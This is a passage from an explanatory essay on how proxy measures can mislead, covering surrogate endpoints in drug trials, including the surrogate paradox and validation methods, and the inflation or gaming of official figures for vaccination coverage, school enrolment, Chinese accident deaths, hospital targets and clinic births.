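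Regulators still approve some drugs based on surrogates. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, describe two such approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it affected blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. The agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced visible plaque in the brain. According to the paper, later results showed no effect on patients' outcomes, and the manufacturer voluntarily withdrew the drug.

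Fleming and DeMets suggest several reasons why a surrogate might mislead. It may be a by-product of the disease, so that changing it does nothing for the patient. The treatment may improve the surrogate but leave other causes of death untouched. It may also help in a way that the surrogate does not reflect, so that a useful treatment appears ineffective. They worry most that the treatment may have unintended effects unrelated to the disease. They admit that they can only speculate about which explanation fits each case, because even in hindsight nobody fully understands how the diseases and drugs work.

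### How a better proxy can mean more deaths

An invented example shows how an unintended effect can produce the surrogate paradox, improving the surrogate but worsening the outcome. Suppose that without a drug, 20% of patients have suppressed arrhythmia. Their risk of death is 4%, and everyone else's is 8%. The drug raises the share with suppressed arrhythmia to 80%, but it also poisons the heart in some other way that adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk. Overall mortality is then

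without the drug: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 8% = 7.2%

with the drug: 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 13% = 9.8%.

Someone who knew only the drug's effect on arrhythmia would have predicted a death rate of 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 8% = 4.8%. Suppressing arrhythmia does lower the death rate by the expected 2.4 points, but the drug's added harm raises it by 5 points. The drug would increase deaths even if it suppressed arrhythmia in every patient.

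The correlation between suppression and survival does not reveal this. In both groups, patients with suppressed arrhythmia have a risk 4 percentage points lower than the other patients in their group. If researchers pool two groups of equal size and ignore who took the drug, mortality is 8% among patients with suppressed arrhythmia and 9% among the rest, so suppression still looks protective. Fleming and DeMets argue that a measure can correlate with an outcome without being a valid surrogate for it.

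### The Prentice criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard in 1989. A valid surrogate should allow researchers to test whether a treatment affects the outcome by testing whether it affects the surrogate. For this to work, Prentice essentially required the surrogate to correlate with the outcome and to capture the treatment's whole net effect on it. If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the second requirement is

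P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once you know a patient's surrogate value, learning whether they took the drug should not change your estimate of the outcome. The invented drug fails this test, since patients with suppressed arrhythmia have a 4% risk without it and 9% with it. A *surrogate index*, which predicts a long-term outcome from several early measurements, can capture more of a treatment's effects than a single surrogate, but it could still miss a hidden harm like this one.

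The first requirement is usually easy to check. The second is harder because it means showing that a difference does not exist. A trial with few deaths may be too small to detect a difference between treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value, even if one exists.

A less demanding approach is to estimate what proportion of the treatment's effect passes through the surrogate. Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau (2025) warn in *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* that simply adjusting for the surrogate can bias this estimate, because other factors may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. The proportion can also be hard to interpret. In the invented example, suppression lowers mortality by 2.4 points while total mortality rises by 2.6, so the proportion is about −92%.

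### Three conditions that rule out the paradox

A surrogate does not have to capture the whole effect of a treatment to get its direction right. Hsiao and colleagues cite three conditions that the statisticians Wang and Taylor proposed in 2002, which together guarantee that a treatment does no harm on average. Write S₁ and S₀ for the surrogate with and without treatment, and μ₁(s) and μ₀(s) for the average outcome at surrogate value s with and without treatment. Higher values are better. The conditions are:

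- Untreated patients with better surrogate values do at least as well on average as those with worse ones, so μ₀(s) never falls as s rises.
- Treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, or at least never lowers it: P(S₁ > s) ≥ P(S₀ > s) for every s.
- At any given surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones: μ₁(s) ≥ μ₀(s).

To see why these are enough, split the treatment's average effect on the outcome into two parts:

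E[μ₁(S₁)] − E[μ₀(S₀)] = E[μ₁(S₁) − μ₀(S₁)] + (E[μ₀(S₁)] − E[μ₀(S₀)]).

The first part compares treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate value, and the third condition prevents it from being negative. The second part is the benefit predicted from the surrogate alone, and the first two conditions prevent it from being negative.

The invented drug does not meet the third condition. Survival is 5 points lower with the drug in both groups, at 91% rather than 96% among patients with suppressed arrhythmia and 87% rather than 92% among the others. The first part of the formula is therefore −5 points and the second is +2.4, so overall survival is 2.6 points lower with the drug.

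A treatment can break these conditions and still help. If the drug added 2 points of risk instead of 5, it would still fail the third condition, but mortality would fall from 7.2% to 6.8%. A failed condition is therefore a reason to investigate a surrogate further, not proof that it is useless. A more serious limitation is that researchers can check the first and third conditions only in a study that measured the outcome, where they can already see whether the treatment did harm. If they rely on the same conditions in the next study, they are assuming that the relationship between surrogate and outcome has not changed.

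### Evidence from many trials

Researchers can test that assumption by comparing many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. In 2000 the statistician Marc Buyse and colleagues separated two kinds of association. Predicting which patients will do well requires an association between patients, meaning that those with better surrogate values also have better outcomes. To judge a new treatment, researchers need an association between treatment effects, meaning that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

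Suppose researchers test four drugs in patients like those in the invented example, with 20% already having suppressed arrhythmia. Each drug has a side effect of a different size:

| Drug | Rise in share with suppressed arrhythmia | Risk added by side effect | Net change in mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 points | 5 points | +2.6 points |
| B | 40 points | 0 points | −1.6 points |
| C | 20 points | 1 point | +0.2 points |
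| D | 50 points | 3 points | +1.0 point |

In every group of every trial, patients with suppressed arrhythmia have a risk 4 points lower than the others. Across the trials, however, the drugs that suppress arrhythmia most tend to cause the most deaths. Drug A is the best suppressor and the most dangerous of the four drugs, so a company that chose by suppression would choose it.

In the simplest version of the method, as Le Coent and colleagues explain, researchers estimate each trial's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, then use the first to predict the second. They measure how well the surrogate works across trials by the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain. They can also calculate the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts no harm to patients. In the example, if every drug added 1 point of risk, a drug would have to raise the share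 of patients with suppressed arrhythmia by at least 25 points to avoid increasing deaths.

A surrogate that works well on average may still fail in the next trial. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new, similar trial is likely to fall. Suppose that in ten trials the surrogate overstated the treatment's benefit by 2 points on average, with a standard error of 2 points, and that the true error varied between trials with a standard deviation of 6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average error is about −3 to +7 points, but the prediction interval for the next trial is about −12 to +16. More trials would narrow the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval, because the differences between trials would remain.

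### How far to trust a surrogate in a new study

Often only one earlier trial has measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Hsiao and colleagues propose a way to examine the risk of harm in such cases. They use the earlier trial to estimate two curves showing how the outcome depends on the surrogate, one with treatment and one without. They then generate hundreds of random variations of the two curves and apply each pair to the surrogate values from the new study. They call the share of pairs that imply the treatment is harmful the "resilience probability", so a low value is reassuring.

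One analysis used two HIV trials that compared three-drug with two-drug treatment. The surrogate was the change in patients' count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The estimated probability of harm was 1.4%.

This figure depends on how far the relationship could plausibly have shifted between the trials. Hsiao and colleagues had to choose that range themselves because one earlier trial was not enough to estimate it. The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose past data on arrhythmia predict that the invented drug will lower mortality by 2.4 points. If the prediction error is normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, the probability of harm is under 1%, but with a standard deviation of 5 points it is 32%. Hsiao and colleagues partly address this by also reporting which sizes of shift would not change their conclusion.

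The HIV result also can't be checked, because the second trial did not measure the virus. The amount of virus is itself a laboratory measurement, and AIDS symptoms and death matter more to patients. Fleming and DeMets reported in 1996 that CD4 counts failed the Prentice criterion as a surrogate for those outcomes.

*A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) estimates the size of the shift from several earlier studies, so that users don't have to choose it. Hsiao and Parast assume that each study's curves are random variations on a common pair of curves, and that the new study's curves will vary in the same way. The method worked well in simulations when they fitted flexible curves. In one simulation where the true probability of harm was 8%, the method estimated 8% with flexible curves but 84% with straight lines.

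Hsiao and Parast tested their method on data from clinical trials that compared two schizophrenia drugs. They treated 28 psychiatrists in these trials as if each had run a separate study, with a short symptom questionnaire as the surrogate for a longer one. They set aside one psychiatrist whose patients showed the surrogate paradox and another whose patients did not, then used data from the other 26 to estimate the probability of harm for each. The estimates were 15% for the first and 2% for the second, with standard errors of 35 and 31 percentage points. They conclude that the method can tell such cases apart, but the standard errors are far too large to support that conclusion. Because all the psychiatrists compared the same two drugs, the example also could not test whether the method works for a new drug with a new side effect.

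*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of uncertainty, which is that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A drug that helps everyone slightly can produce the same averages as one that helps half the patients greatly and harms the rest, so even a perfect trial does not show whether the patients whose surrogate improved are the ones who benefited. Liu and colleagues consider a wide range of possibilities and look for the way of using the surrogate that performs best in the worst of them. If no way of using it is reliably better than ignoring it, their method gives the surrogate almost no weight.

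They applied this to trials in chronic kidney disease, using the change in kidney function after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years. On a scale where 0 means the surrogate has no guaranteed value, the surrogate scored 0.60, 0.28 or 0.00 for the same group of patients, depending on which of three other trials supplied the data. The largest trial, with 8,150 patients, produced the score of 0.00. The standard errors were between 0.18 and 0.27, so chance could account for some of the difference between the scores.

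The method assumes that patients with the same baseline characteristics would respond the same way in the trial that supplied the data and the one under study. This is hard to believe in the kidney example, where the patients under study were in a trial of diets, but two of the three other trials tested drugs. Liu and colleagues also note that their main guarantee is about whether the effects on the surrogate and the outcome tend to go together in individual patients, and does not by itself rule out the ordinary surrogate paradox, in which the average patient is worse off.

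### When the outcome is rare

All these methods require past trials with enough outcomes to show how outcomes depend on the surrogate. Detecting the invented drug's effect, a rise in mortality from 7.2% to 9.8%, would take about 1,800 patients in each group, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power. If every risk were a hundred times smaller, so that mortality rose from 0.072% to 0.098%, each group would need about 197,000 patients. Validating a surrogate across many trials would require several trials of that size.

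CAST was feasible because death was common among its patients. Its designers expected 11% of them to die suddenly within three years. By contrast, Fleming and DeMets estimate that a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer might have needed more than 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptoms or deaths. The researchers used biopsies as a surrogate, which cut the number to about a third. But around 30% of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms, and fewer than 3% will die of it. The drug could therefore reduce positive biopsies without preventing any deaths, and this was hard to check because deaths were so rare.

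Researchers can sometimes use evidence from places where the outcome is more common. Hughes and colleagues give the example of yellow fever vaccines in Europe, where the virus does not circulate. Researchers there measure antibodies because they cannot count infections. Any evidence that these antibodies prevent infection has to come from elsewhere, and researchers must assume the relationship is the same in European patients.

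Evidence from trials of other treatments is weakest when the treatment being judged is new. Fleming and DeMets regard blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for judging low-dose diuretics, but caution that it could be misleading for a new drug that lowers blood pressure in another way. Earlier trials show how much a surrogate's reliability varied among the treatments already tested, but they can't reveal a side effect that none of those treatments had.

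Fleming and DeMets therefore recommend using surrogates to decide which treatments deserve a large trial, and measuring the real outcome in that trial. With very rare outcomes, even a large trial may not be enough. Suppose a disease kills 2 people in 10,000 and a drug halves that risk. A side effect that killed just over 1 person in 10,000 would cancel the benefit, but if 10,000 people took the drug in a trial, there would be more than a one in three chance that the side effect killed none of them.

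## Official figures compared with independent evidence

Researchers who study government programmes can rarely measure a proxy and an outcome in the same people, as clinical trials can, but they can often check whether the reported proxy is accurate. For example, a ministry may report 90% vaccination coverage when its staff have vaccinated far fewer than 90% of children.

People under pressure to reach a target can falsify records, for example by entering vaccinations that nobody gave. They can change definitions, so that a death at work is classified as a natural death. They can shift effort away from work that doesn't count towards the target. They can also make real improvements.

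Researchers mainly use two methods to tell these responses apart. One compares official records with household surveys. The other looks for a suspiciously large number of results that barely reach a target. Both methods test the reported proxy but not its link to the goal. For example, a survey can confirm that vaccination coverage rose, but it doesn't measure how many lives the vaccines saved.

### Gavi's payments for vaccinated children

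In 2000 Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, offered governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Health officials call the third dose DTP3 and often use the share of children who receive it as a proxy for how well a country's whole vaccination system works. Gavi took the number of children from governments' own records, so a government could earn more by vaccinating more children or by overstating how many it had vaccinated.

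*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official vaccination coverage with household surveys in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. In the 51 countries that had received Gavi's payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children. The surveys implied 7.4 million, with a plausible range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. At $20 per additional child, Gavi should have paid about $150 million based on the survey estimate, but it paid $290 million.

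A breakdown from the researchers' university, the University of Washington, shows that 39 of the 51 countries (76%) over-reported their increase, although the university's announcement gives the share as "two out of three". Six overestimated the increase by four times, 10 by more than double and 23 by less than double. Eight under-reported it. Niger and Mali reported coverage of almost 100%, while surveys showed it was closer to 50%.

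A gap of this kind does not by itself show that the payments led to false reports, because surveys have errors too. Let r be the error in the official figure and s the error in the survey. Subtracting one figure from the other cancels out true coverage and leaves

official coverage − survey coverage = r − s.

If the survey error stays about the same from year to year, it also cancels out when researchers measure changes in the gap. Lim and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap widened in countries that received payments, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for trends that affected all of them, and found that it did. But much of the gap predated the payments. Worldwide, official coverage was already 12 percentage points above survey coverage when Gavi began (81% against 69%), and 16 points above by 2006 (90% against 74%).

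Gavi replied that surveys tend to give low figures, perhaps because they rely on mothers to remember each vaccination. It had chosen official records because managers need timely data and it wanted to strengthen governments' own systems instead of building parallel ones. It suspended further payments while a group of experts examined the problem, and pointed out that nobody had found any misuse of the money. Stephen Lim, who also did not allege fraud, said the researchers did not know exactly why the figures differed, but suggested poor record-keeping in health centres and pressure on staff to meet their supervisors' targets as possible reasons.

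Sandefur and Glassman (2015) also concluded in *The Political Economy of Bad Data* that the payments encouraged governments to exaggerate. Their Center for Global Development summary, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, puts the resulting overestimate at 5% of coverage across 41 African countries.

### Evidence against a simple story of false reports

If clerks were inventing vaccinations to earn money, they should have inflated records of DTP3 more than records of vaccines that earned them nothing. Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, checked this against 71 national surveys of children due for vaccination between 2009 and 2013. Official DTP3 coverage was typically 27 points above the survey figure. The difference for other vaccines ranged from 26 to 30 points, so DTP3 coverage was not unusually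 inflated. Nor was it among countries eligible for Gavi's support, although their records were more inflated for every vaccine.

This is good evidence that nobody was inflating DTP3 figures alone in those years, but it is weaker evidence against Lim and colleagues. Gavi had suspended the $20 payments in 2008 and later replaced them, so the incentive may have been much weaker in the years Dolan and MacNeil studied. A clerk who invents a child's visit would also probably record every vaccine due at that visit, which would inflate the figures for all of them.

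Coverage figures can also be badly wrong when every recorded vaccination is genuine. Coverage is the number of vaccinated children divided by the number who should have the vaccine, and officials often have to estimate the second number. If a district vaccinates 900 children and officials think it has 1,000 when it has 1,400, they will report coverage of 90% instead of 64%. *Estimation of child vaccination coverage at state and national levels in India* notes that official DTP3 coverage in the state of Chhattisgarh was 120% for children born in 2005.

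According to the *Conference Report on the 2025 Annual Review of the Essential Programme*, official records put measles vaccination in the Democratic Republic of the Congo at 95% in 2025, while the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF had estimated 55% for 2024. The report attributes the inflated records mainly to outdated population figures; the country held its last census in 1984. From January to October 2025, 163 of the country's 519 health zones had at least one confirmed measles outbreak, which fits the lower estimate much better. Staff plan their work from the official records, so they may miss many of the children who still need vaccines.

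Some of the progress in countries that Gavi supported was real. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* checked its results against household surveys, which governments could not inflate by changing their records. It estimates that Gavi's support raised DTP vaccination by about 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 14) and measles vaccination by about 11 (5 to 17). Because the $20 payments depended on DTP3, the rise in measles vaccination is some reassurance that health workers did not neglect other vaccines to earn them. However, these estimates cover all of Gavi's support, so they cannot isolate the effect of the payments.

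In *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates*, Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues (2015) compared countries on either side of Gavi's income limit. They found that Gavi's aid displaced other vaccination efforts and did not raise coverage for cheap, established vaccines, though it seemed to help with some newer, more expensive ones. Their comparison applies to countries near the limit, so Gavi may still have raised coverage in the poorest countries.

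### School enrolment in Africa

Kenya abolished fees in government primary schools in 2003. The education ministry's records show a large jump in enrolment that year, but the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013) reports that two sets of household surveys show no rise. Without fees, schools came to depend on central government, which gave more teachers and money to schools that reported more pupils. Parents who answered the surveys had no reason to exaggerate.

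Sandefur and Glassman looked for the same pattern in 46 surveys from 21 African countries. On average, enrolment rose by 3.1 percentage points more in official records than in the surveys, which made the increase look about a third larger. They then compared how the gap changed in countries that abolished fees with how it changed elsewhere. Official enrolment was 2.4 points above the survey figure before countries abolished fees, and the gap grew by roughly 10 points afterwards.

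The timing is strong evidence that the change in funding affected the records, but it does not prove that head teachers lied. When school becomes free, more parents may register children who then rarely attend. A school could honestly list those children as enrolled while their parents tell an interviewer that they are not at school.

According to Sandefur and Glassman, Gavi's payments gave governments a reason to mislead a foreign donor, while the school grants gave schools a reason to mislead their own government, which might then send textbooks and teachers to the wrong places. A donor that audits only the national ministry would miss the schools' misreporting, because the ministry may believe its figures.

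### Errors in surveys

*Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists two surveys of DTP3 coverage in Pakistan in 2012, one estimating 65% and the other 81%. In the survey with the lower estimate, cards confirmed the vaccination for only 32% of children, and the other 33% relied on families' memory. Dolan and MacNeil counted only vaccinations confirmed on cards, so the gaps of 26 to 30 points they found partly reflect missing cards and overstate the error in the official records.

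Official figures can also be lower than independent estimates. In *Did COVID-19 vaccination in Africa progress quicker than we thought?*, Markhof and colleagues report that phone surveys in 36 low- and middle-income countries during the pandemic gave Covid-19 vaccination rates that were on average 47% higher than official records. To find out why, they ran six experiments in sub-Saharan Africa, changing one feature of a survey at a time.

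The largest error came from how respondents were chosen. Interviewers often spoke to heads of household, who are more likely to be older and male than the population as a whole. Choosing someone at random, or asking one person about everyone in the household, cut the gap by 42% on average. Other suspected causes made no difference. Respondents gave similar answers when interviewers told them which answer they expected, and interviews in person produced the same large gaps as interviews by phone.

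After this correction, surveys in sub-Saharan Africa were still 9 percentage points above official records, when most of the countries had officially vaccinated barely 15% of their people. The official figures were probably too low because they were updated late. Markhof and colleagues could not test the records by experiment, but they found that about two-thirds of countries in the region had gone two months or more without an update, and over half had at some point added 5 percentage points or more in a single report.

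Bloland and MacNeil (2019), in *Defining & assessing the quality, usability, and utilization of immunization data*, warn that no source is accurate enough to serve as a standard for the others, and that two sources can agree and both be wrong. For example, an analyst who assumed that surveys are always right would have found exaggeration in the childhood vaccination records and concealment in the Covid-19 records, and the second conclusion would probably have been wrong. Bloland and MacNeil add that inflated records can still be useful if the inflation is steady, because a sudden drop would alert a supervisor. Payments tied to the records could make the inflation less steady.

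### How Gavi and the WHO changed their methods

In 2011 Gavi's board decided to merge the $20 scheme and its other cash support into a single programme of grants for health systems. Gavi attached performance-based payments to these grants from 2012, so it still rewarded results, but in a different way. Countries applying for support must also have carried out a national coverage survey within the previous five years, according to *Implementing WHO guidance on conducting and analysing vaccination coverage cluster surveys*.

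The WHO and UNICEF publish their own estimates of vaccination coverage each year, using official records, surveys and the judgement of local experts. *Infant vaccination coverage trajectories and immunisation system archetypes* (2026) describes the main rule. The two organisations use the official figure if it is within 10 percentage points of the survey figure, but use the survey figure if the two conflict and the survey seems more reliable.

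This rule catches gross exaggeration, such as Niger's and Mali's in the 2000s, but misses smaller exaggerations. An overestimate of 5%, which Sandefur and Glassman attribute to Gavi's payments, would fall well within the margin. A narrower margin would catch more of these cases, but it would also replace many sound records with surveys that may be wrong by 10 points or more.

### China's ceilings for accidental deaths

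The other design needs no survey, because it looks for a jump in the number of official results at the target. Suppose a ministry pays a bonus to districts that reach 80% coverage. If results depend on many small influences, about as many districts should finish between 79% and 80% as between 80% and 81%. If 5 finish just below the target and 40 just above it, the target has probably affected the figures. To test for a jump, researchers draw a histogram of the results, fit a smooth line to the bars on each side of the target, and compare the heights of the two lines at the target.

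In 2004 China's work-safety regulator began giving each province "death ceilings", which were annual limits on accidental deaths, both in total and in categories such as coal mining, fires and road accidents. Officials in a province that exceeded its ceilings risked missing promotion. Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. Accidental deaths seem well suited to a target, because they are hard to hide and are close to what the government wanted to reduce.

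In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Fisman and Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a ratio of 1 or less met the target. Many provinces finished just under 1 and very few just over it. This drop at 1 appeared in all eight categories they studied, and for total deaths the probability of so large a drop arising by chance was below one in a thousand. The drop was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to conceal or reclassify. Figures from three-quarters of the way through the year showed no comparable drop, except in coal mining.

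Fisman and Wang describe how officials could lower the count without concealing deaths. A Chinese newspaper reported that someone injured on the road counted as a road death only if they died within seven days. Hospitals therefore had a reason to keep badly injured people alive until the eighth day, especially near the end of the year. Officials also had discretion over which deaths counted as workplace accidents. In the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman says the researchers do not claim that deaths went unreported, only that officials found some way to "fudge the numbers".

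Safer roads and workplaces are unlikely to explain the jump at the ceiling, because the number of deaths varies by chance from year to year. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 1,300 deaths and improves safety until it can expect 1,280. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is about 36, so the province would still exceed its ceiling in more than one year in four. Real safety measures would shift the whole distribution of results and leave it smooth at the ceiling. Officials might make the jump slightly sharper by closing mines in December, but road accidents made up nearly 80% of the deaths, and officials cannot control traffic that precisely.

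The jump is not enough to tell how much of the 45% fall was real. Provinces may have prevented many deaths and then removed the last few from the figures. Fisman and Wang had no independent count of accidental deaths to check against. For industrial accidents, they could compare the figures with those from before 2004. Falls of more than about 10% in a year were no more common after the ceilings were introduced than before, while increases became rarer. Officials could have produced this pattern by editing the figures in bad years or by preventing accidents that would have made those years bad.

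Some provinces went further and made local officials' promotions depend on staying within local death ceilings. Fisman and Wang estimate that these rules lowered a province's chance of exceeding its ceiling by about 10 percentage points, from 19%. The estimate is only weakly significant, and the rules had no clear effect on the ratio of deaths to the ceiling. The rules may have mainly moved provinces from just above the ceiling to just below it.

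Officials also had a reason to avoid reporting far fewer deaths than the ceiling allowed. Each year's ceiling closely followed the previous year's reported deaths, so a province that reported unusually few would face a lower ceiling the next year. Fisman and Wang looked for signs that provinces inflated their reported deaths to avoid this and found none.

### Influenza vaccination of English hospital staff

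A jump at a target is harder to interpret when people can control the result directly. From winter 2016/17, the National Health Service in England paid hospital trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals, for vaccinating enough of their frontline staff against influenza. A typical trust could earn roughly £1 million to £2 million. The target for full payment was 75% in the first year, then 70%, 75% and 80%.

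*Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* (Liaqat, Gallier and colleagues, 2021) covers between 127 and 137 trusts a year over eight winters. Before the payments, the chief medical officer had recommended 70% coverage, but the median trust reported between 46% and 58%, with no jump at 70%. After the payments began, the median was between 71% and 80%, and a jump appeared at the target every year, moving up and down as the target changed.

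The jump also grew as the deadline approached. In December 2019, about as many trusts were just below the 80% target as just above it. By the end of February, about seven times as many were just above it as just below. Trusts that had narrowly reached the target one year often did so again the next, even when the target had fallen.

These results make it very likely that the payments caused the jump, but they do not show how. A trust might have manipulated its figures, for example by counting student nurses among the vaccinated staff but leaving them out of the total. Or it might have vaccinated staff until it reached 80% and then stopped. The English jump is much weaker evidence of manipulation than the Chinese one, because a hospital manager can count vaccinations and stop at a chosen number, while a provincial governor has no such control over road deaths.

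If trusts stopped at the target, most of the reported increase was genuine and the problem was the lost opportunity to raise coverage further. Liaqat and colleagues note that a payment that rose steadily with coverage might avoid this, but smaller payments for reaching lower levels had produced no jumps at those levels. They suggest that these payments may have been too small to affect behaviour, or that some trusts did not know about them.

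### What each design can detect

| Response | Records compared with surveys | Jump at a target |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified records | Detectable if the survey is accurate, but easily confused with poor population estimates | Detectable if people falsify just enough to reach the target |
| Changed definitions | Detectable if the survey keeps the old definition | Detectable near the target, but looks the same as falsification |
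| Shifted effort | Detectable only if the survey also covers the neglected work | May show that effort stopped at the target, but not what people neglected |
| Real improvement | Detectable as a rise in the survey figures | Not detectable without other evidence |

The choice of design often depends on the scheme. Gavi paid the same $20 for every additional child, so governments had no particular number to reach, and a search for a jump in the reported figures would probably have found nothing however much they exaggerated. China's ceilings gave officials a precise number to stay under, but a household survey would have been little use for checking workplace deaths. At the official 2005 rate of 1.8 deaths per 100,000 people, a survey covering 100,000 people would have found about two. When an outcome is this rare, researchers may have to rely on patterns in the official figures.

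Those patterns reveal only clumsy or minimal cheating. An official who always reports 5% fewer deaths than occurred, or who aims well below the ceiling to avoid suspicion, leaves no sudden jump in the figures. Smooth figures are therefore weak evidence of honesty, especially if officials know that someone is looking for a jump.

### New Zealand's emergency departments

Researchers can distinguish more of these responses if they combine several kinds of evidence. In 2009 New Zealand's government set a target for hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (2019), Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues studied waiting times at four hospitals from 2007 to 2012 and 68 interviews with staff and managers.

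They measured the spike in patients whose recorded stay ended in the last 15 minutes before the limit. For this they took the percentage of admitted patients in that interval and subtracted the average of the percentages in the intervals just before and after it. In 2009 only Hospital 2, which had set its own six-hour target a year earlier, had even a small spike. By 2012 all four hospitals had one:

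| Hospital | Patients within six hours, April–June 2009 | Patients within six hours, October–December 2012 | Spike in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | Over 8 points |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | About 4 points |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | About 4 points |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | About 4 points |

Tenbensel and colleagues also looked at stays recorded as lasting 360 to 369 minutes. They argue that if staff recorded times honestly, about a tenth of these stays should be exactly 360 minutes, the last minute that met the target. The share rose well above that, to 24% in Hospital 2 in 2011. A high share does not prove that staff recorded false times, because a genuine rush to move patients before the deadline would also leave more of them at 360 minutes than at 361.

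The interviews show that some falsification took place. Staff at all four hospitals described, without being asked about gaming, removing patients from the computer system while they were still in the department. One staff member called the practice "quite unsafe". Staff also stopped the clock by moving patients to short-stay units or observation beds, which changed what counted as leaving the department and sometimes did little to speed up care.

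Hospital 4 changed the definition in another way, by counting patients whom family doctors had referred and staff sent straight to a short-stay unit. As a result, 24% of its recorded emergency patients in 2012 had stays of under 15 minutes. Tenbensel and colleagues say this made the target significantly easier to meet. But if the share was the same at the end of that year, excluding everyone with a stay that short would have lowered the hospital's score only from 97.8% to about 97.1%.

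The spikes are also too small to explain most of the improvement in Hospitals 2, 3 and 4. Even if every patient in the spikes had a false record, this would account for only about 4 points of those hospitals' gains, which ranged from 18 to 42 points. In Hospital 1, it would account for more than half of the gain. Gaming could account for more than these estimates, because staff may have stopped the clock earlier for other patients. Tenbensel and colleagues conclude from related research that patients did benefit, mostly in the first 18 months. Gaming intensified later, particularly after two of the hospitals opened larger short-stay units in 2011.

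New Zealand attached no payments to the target, but it published the results, and the health minister put informal pressure on hospital leaders. Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, observe that even these weak incentives produced gaming, which they compare to "gilding the lily" of a real improvement. They doubt that independent checks are enough to fix this, because checks cost money and do not restore trust between hospitals and government.

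Gaming was most common when hospitals were close to the target. It also made the hospitals harder to compare. In Hospital 3, managers applied less pressure and some staff refused to falsify times. Hospital 3 was the only one of the four still far below 95% at the end of 2012, so a ranking by published results would have put it last.

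## Clinic births and maternal deaths

Even accurate figures on clinic births would not show that moving births into clinics saves lives. Researchers have tested this in several ways, including a very large randomised trial, and have struggled to find the expected fall in deaths.

### Skilled attendance as an indicator

Nobody can reliably predict which women will develop a dangerous complication, but most maternal deaths happen during labour or soon afterwards. In *The impact of a nurse mentoring program on the quality of labour*, Ahmed, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) explain that the indicator is used because a woman who gives birth in a clinic with a trained attendant should get emergency care, or a quick referral, if something goes wrong. Surveys can also measure attendance easily, because almost every mother can say who helped her.

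WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* defines the indicator as the percentage of births attended by skilled health personnel, generally doctors, nurses or midwives. The United Nations kept it, along with maternal mortality, when the Sustainable Development Goals replaced the Millennium Development Goals. The World Bank's *Goal 3*, a guide to the health indicators, notes that some surveys count community health workers as skilled, so statisticians have to recalculate the total. Even a correct total doesn't measure what the attendants did during the birth.

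The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) has the latest figures. Skilled health workers attended 80% of births in 2015 and 87% in 2025, so the target of 90% by 2030 is within reach. Maternal mortality fell from 228 deaths per 100,000 live births in 2015 to 197 in 2023. Reaching the 2030 target of below 70 would require a fall of 14.8% a year, compared with an average of 2.2% a year since 2000.

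Attendance may still be helping despite this contrast. Countries affected by conflict or fragile institutions accounted for 61% of maternal deaths in 2023, and their other problems may have offset the gains from attendance. But the UN report now states that coverage alone "cannot drive survival gains".

### India's payments for clinic births

In 2005 India launched Janani Suraksha Yojana (JSY), or the "safe motherhood scheme", which pays women to give birth in a health facility. In the poorer states it focused on, every woman was eligible. Andrew and Vera-Hernández (2020), in *Incentivizing Demand for Supply-Constrained Care*, put the rural payment at 1,400 rupees (about $32), or 28 days' pay for a casual labourer. Community health workers received 600 rupees for each woman they brought in. The facilities received no extra money for the additional births.

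The share of births in clinics in nine poorer Indian states rose from 20% in 2005 to 49% in 2010, according to Randive, Diwan and De Costa (2013) in *India's Conditional Cash Transfer Programme (the JSY) to Promote Institutional Birth*. Some of this rise would have happened without JSY. Andrew and Vera-Hernández compared districts that started the scheme at different times, and attribute a rise of about 8 percentage points to it in its first few years.

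Maternal mortality in India fell from 327 deaths per 100,000 births in 1999–2001 to 212 in 2007–09. The decline began before JSY, and Chaturvedi, De Costa and Raven (2015) note in *Does the Janani Suraksha Yojana cash transfer programme to promote facility births* that it continued along much the same trend afterwards.

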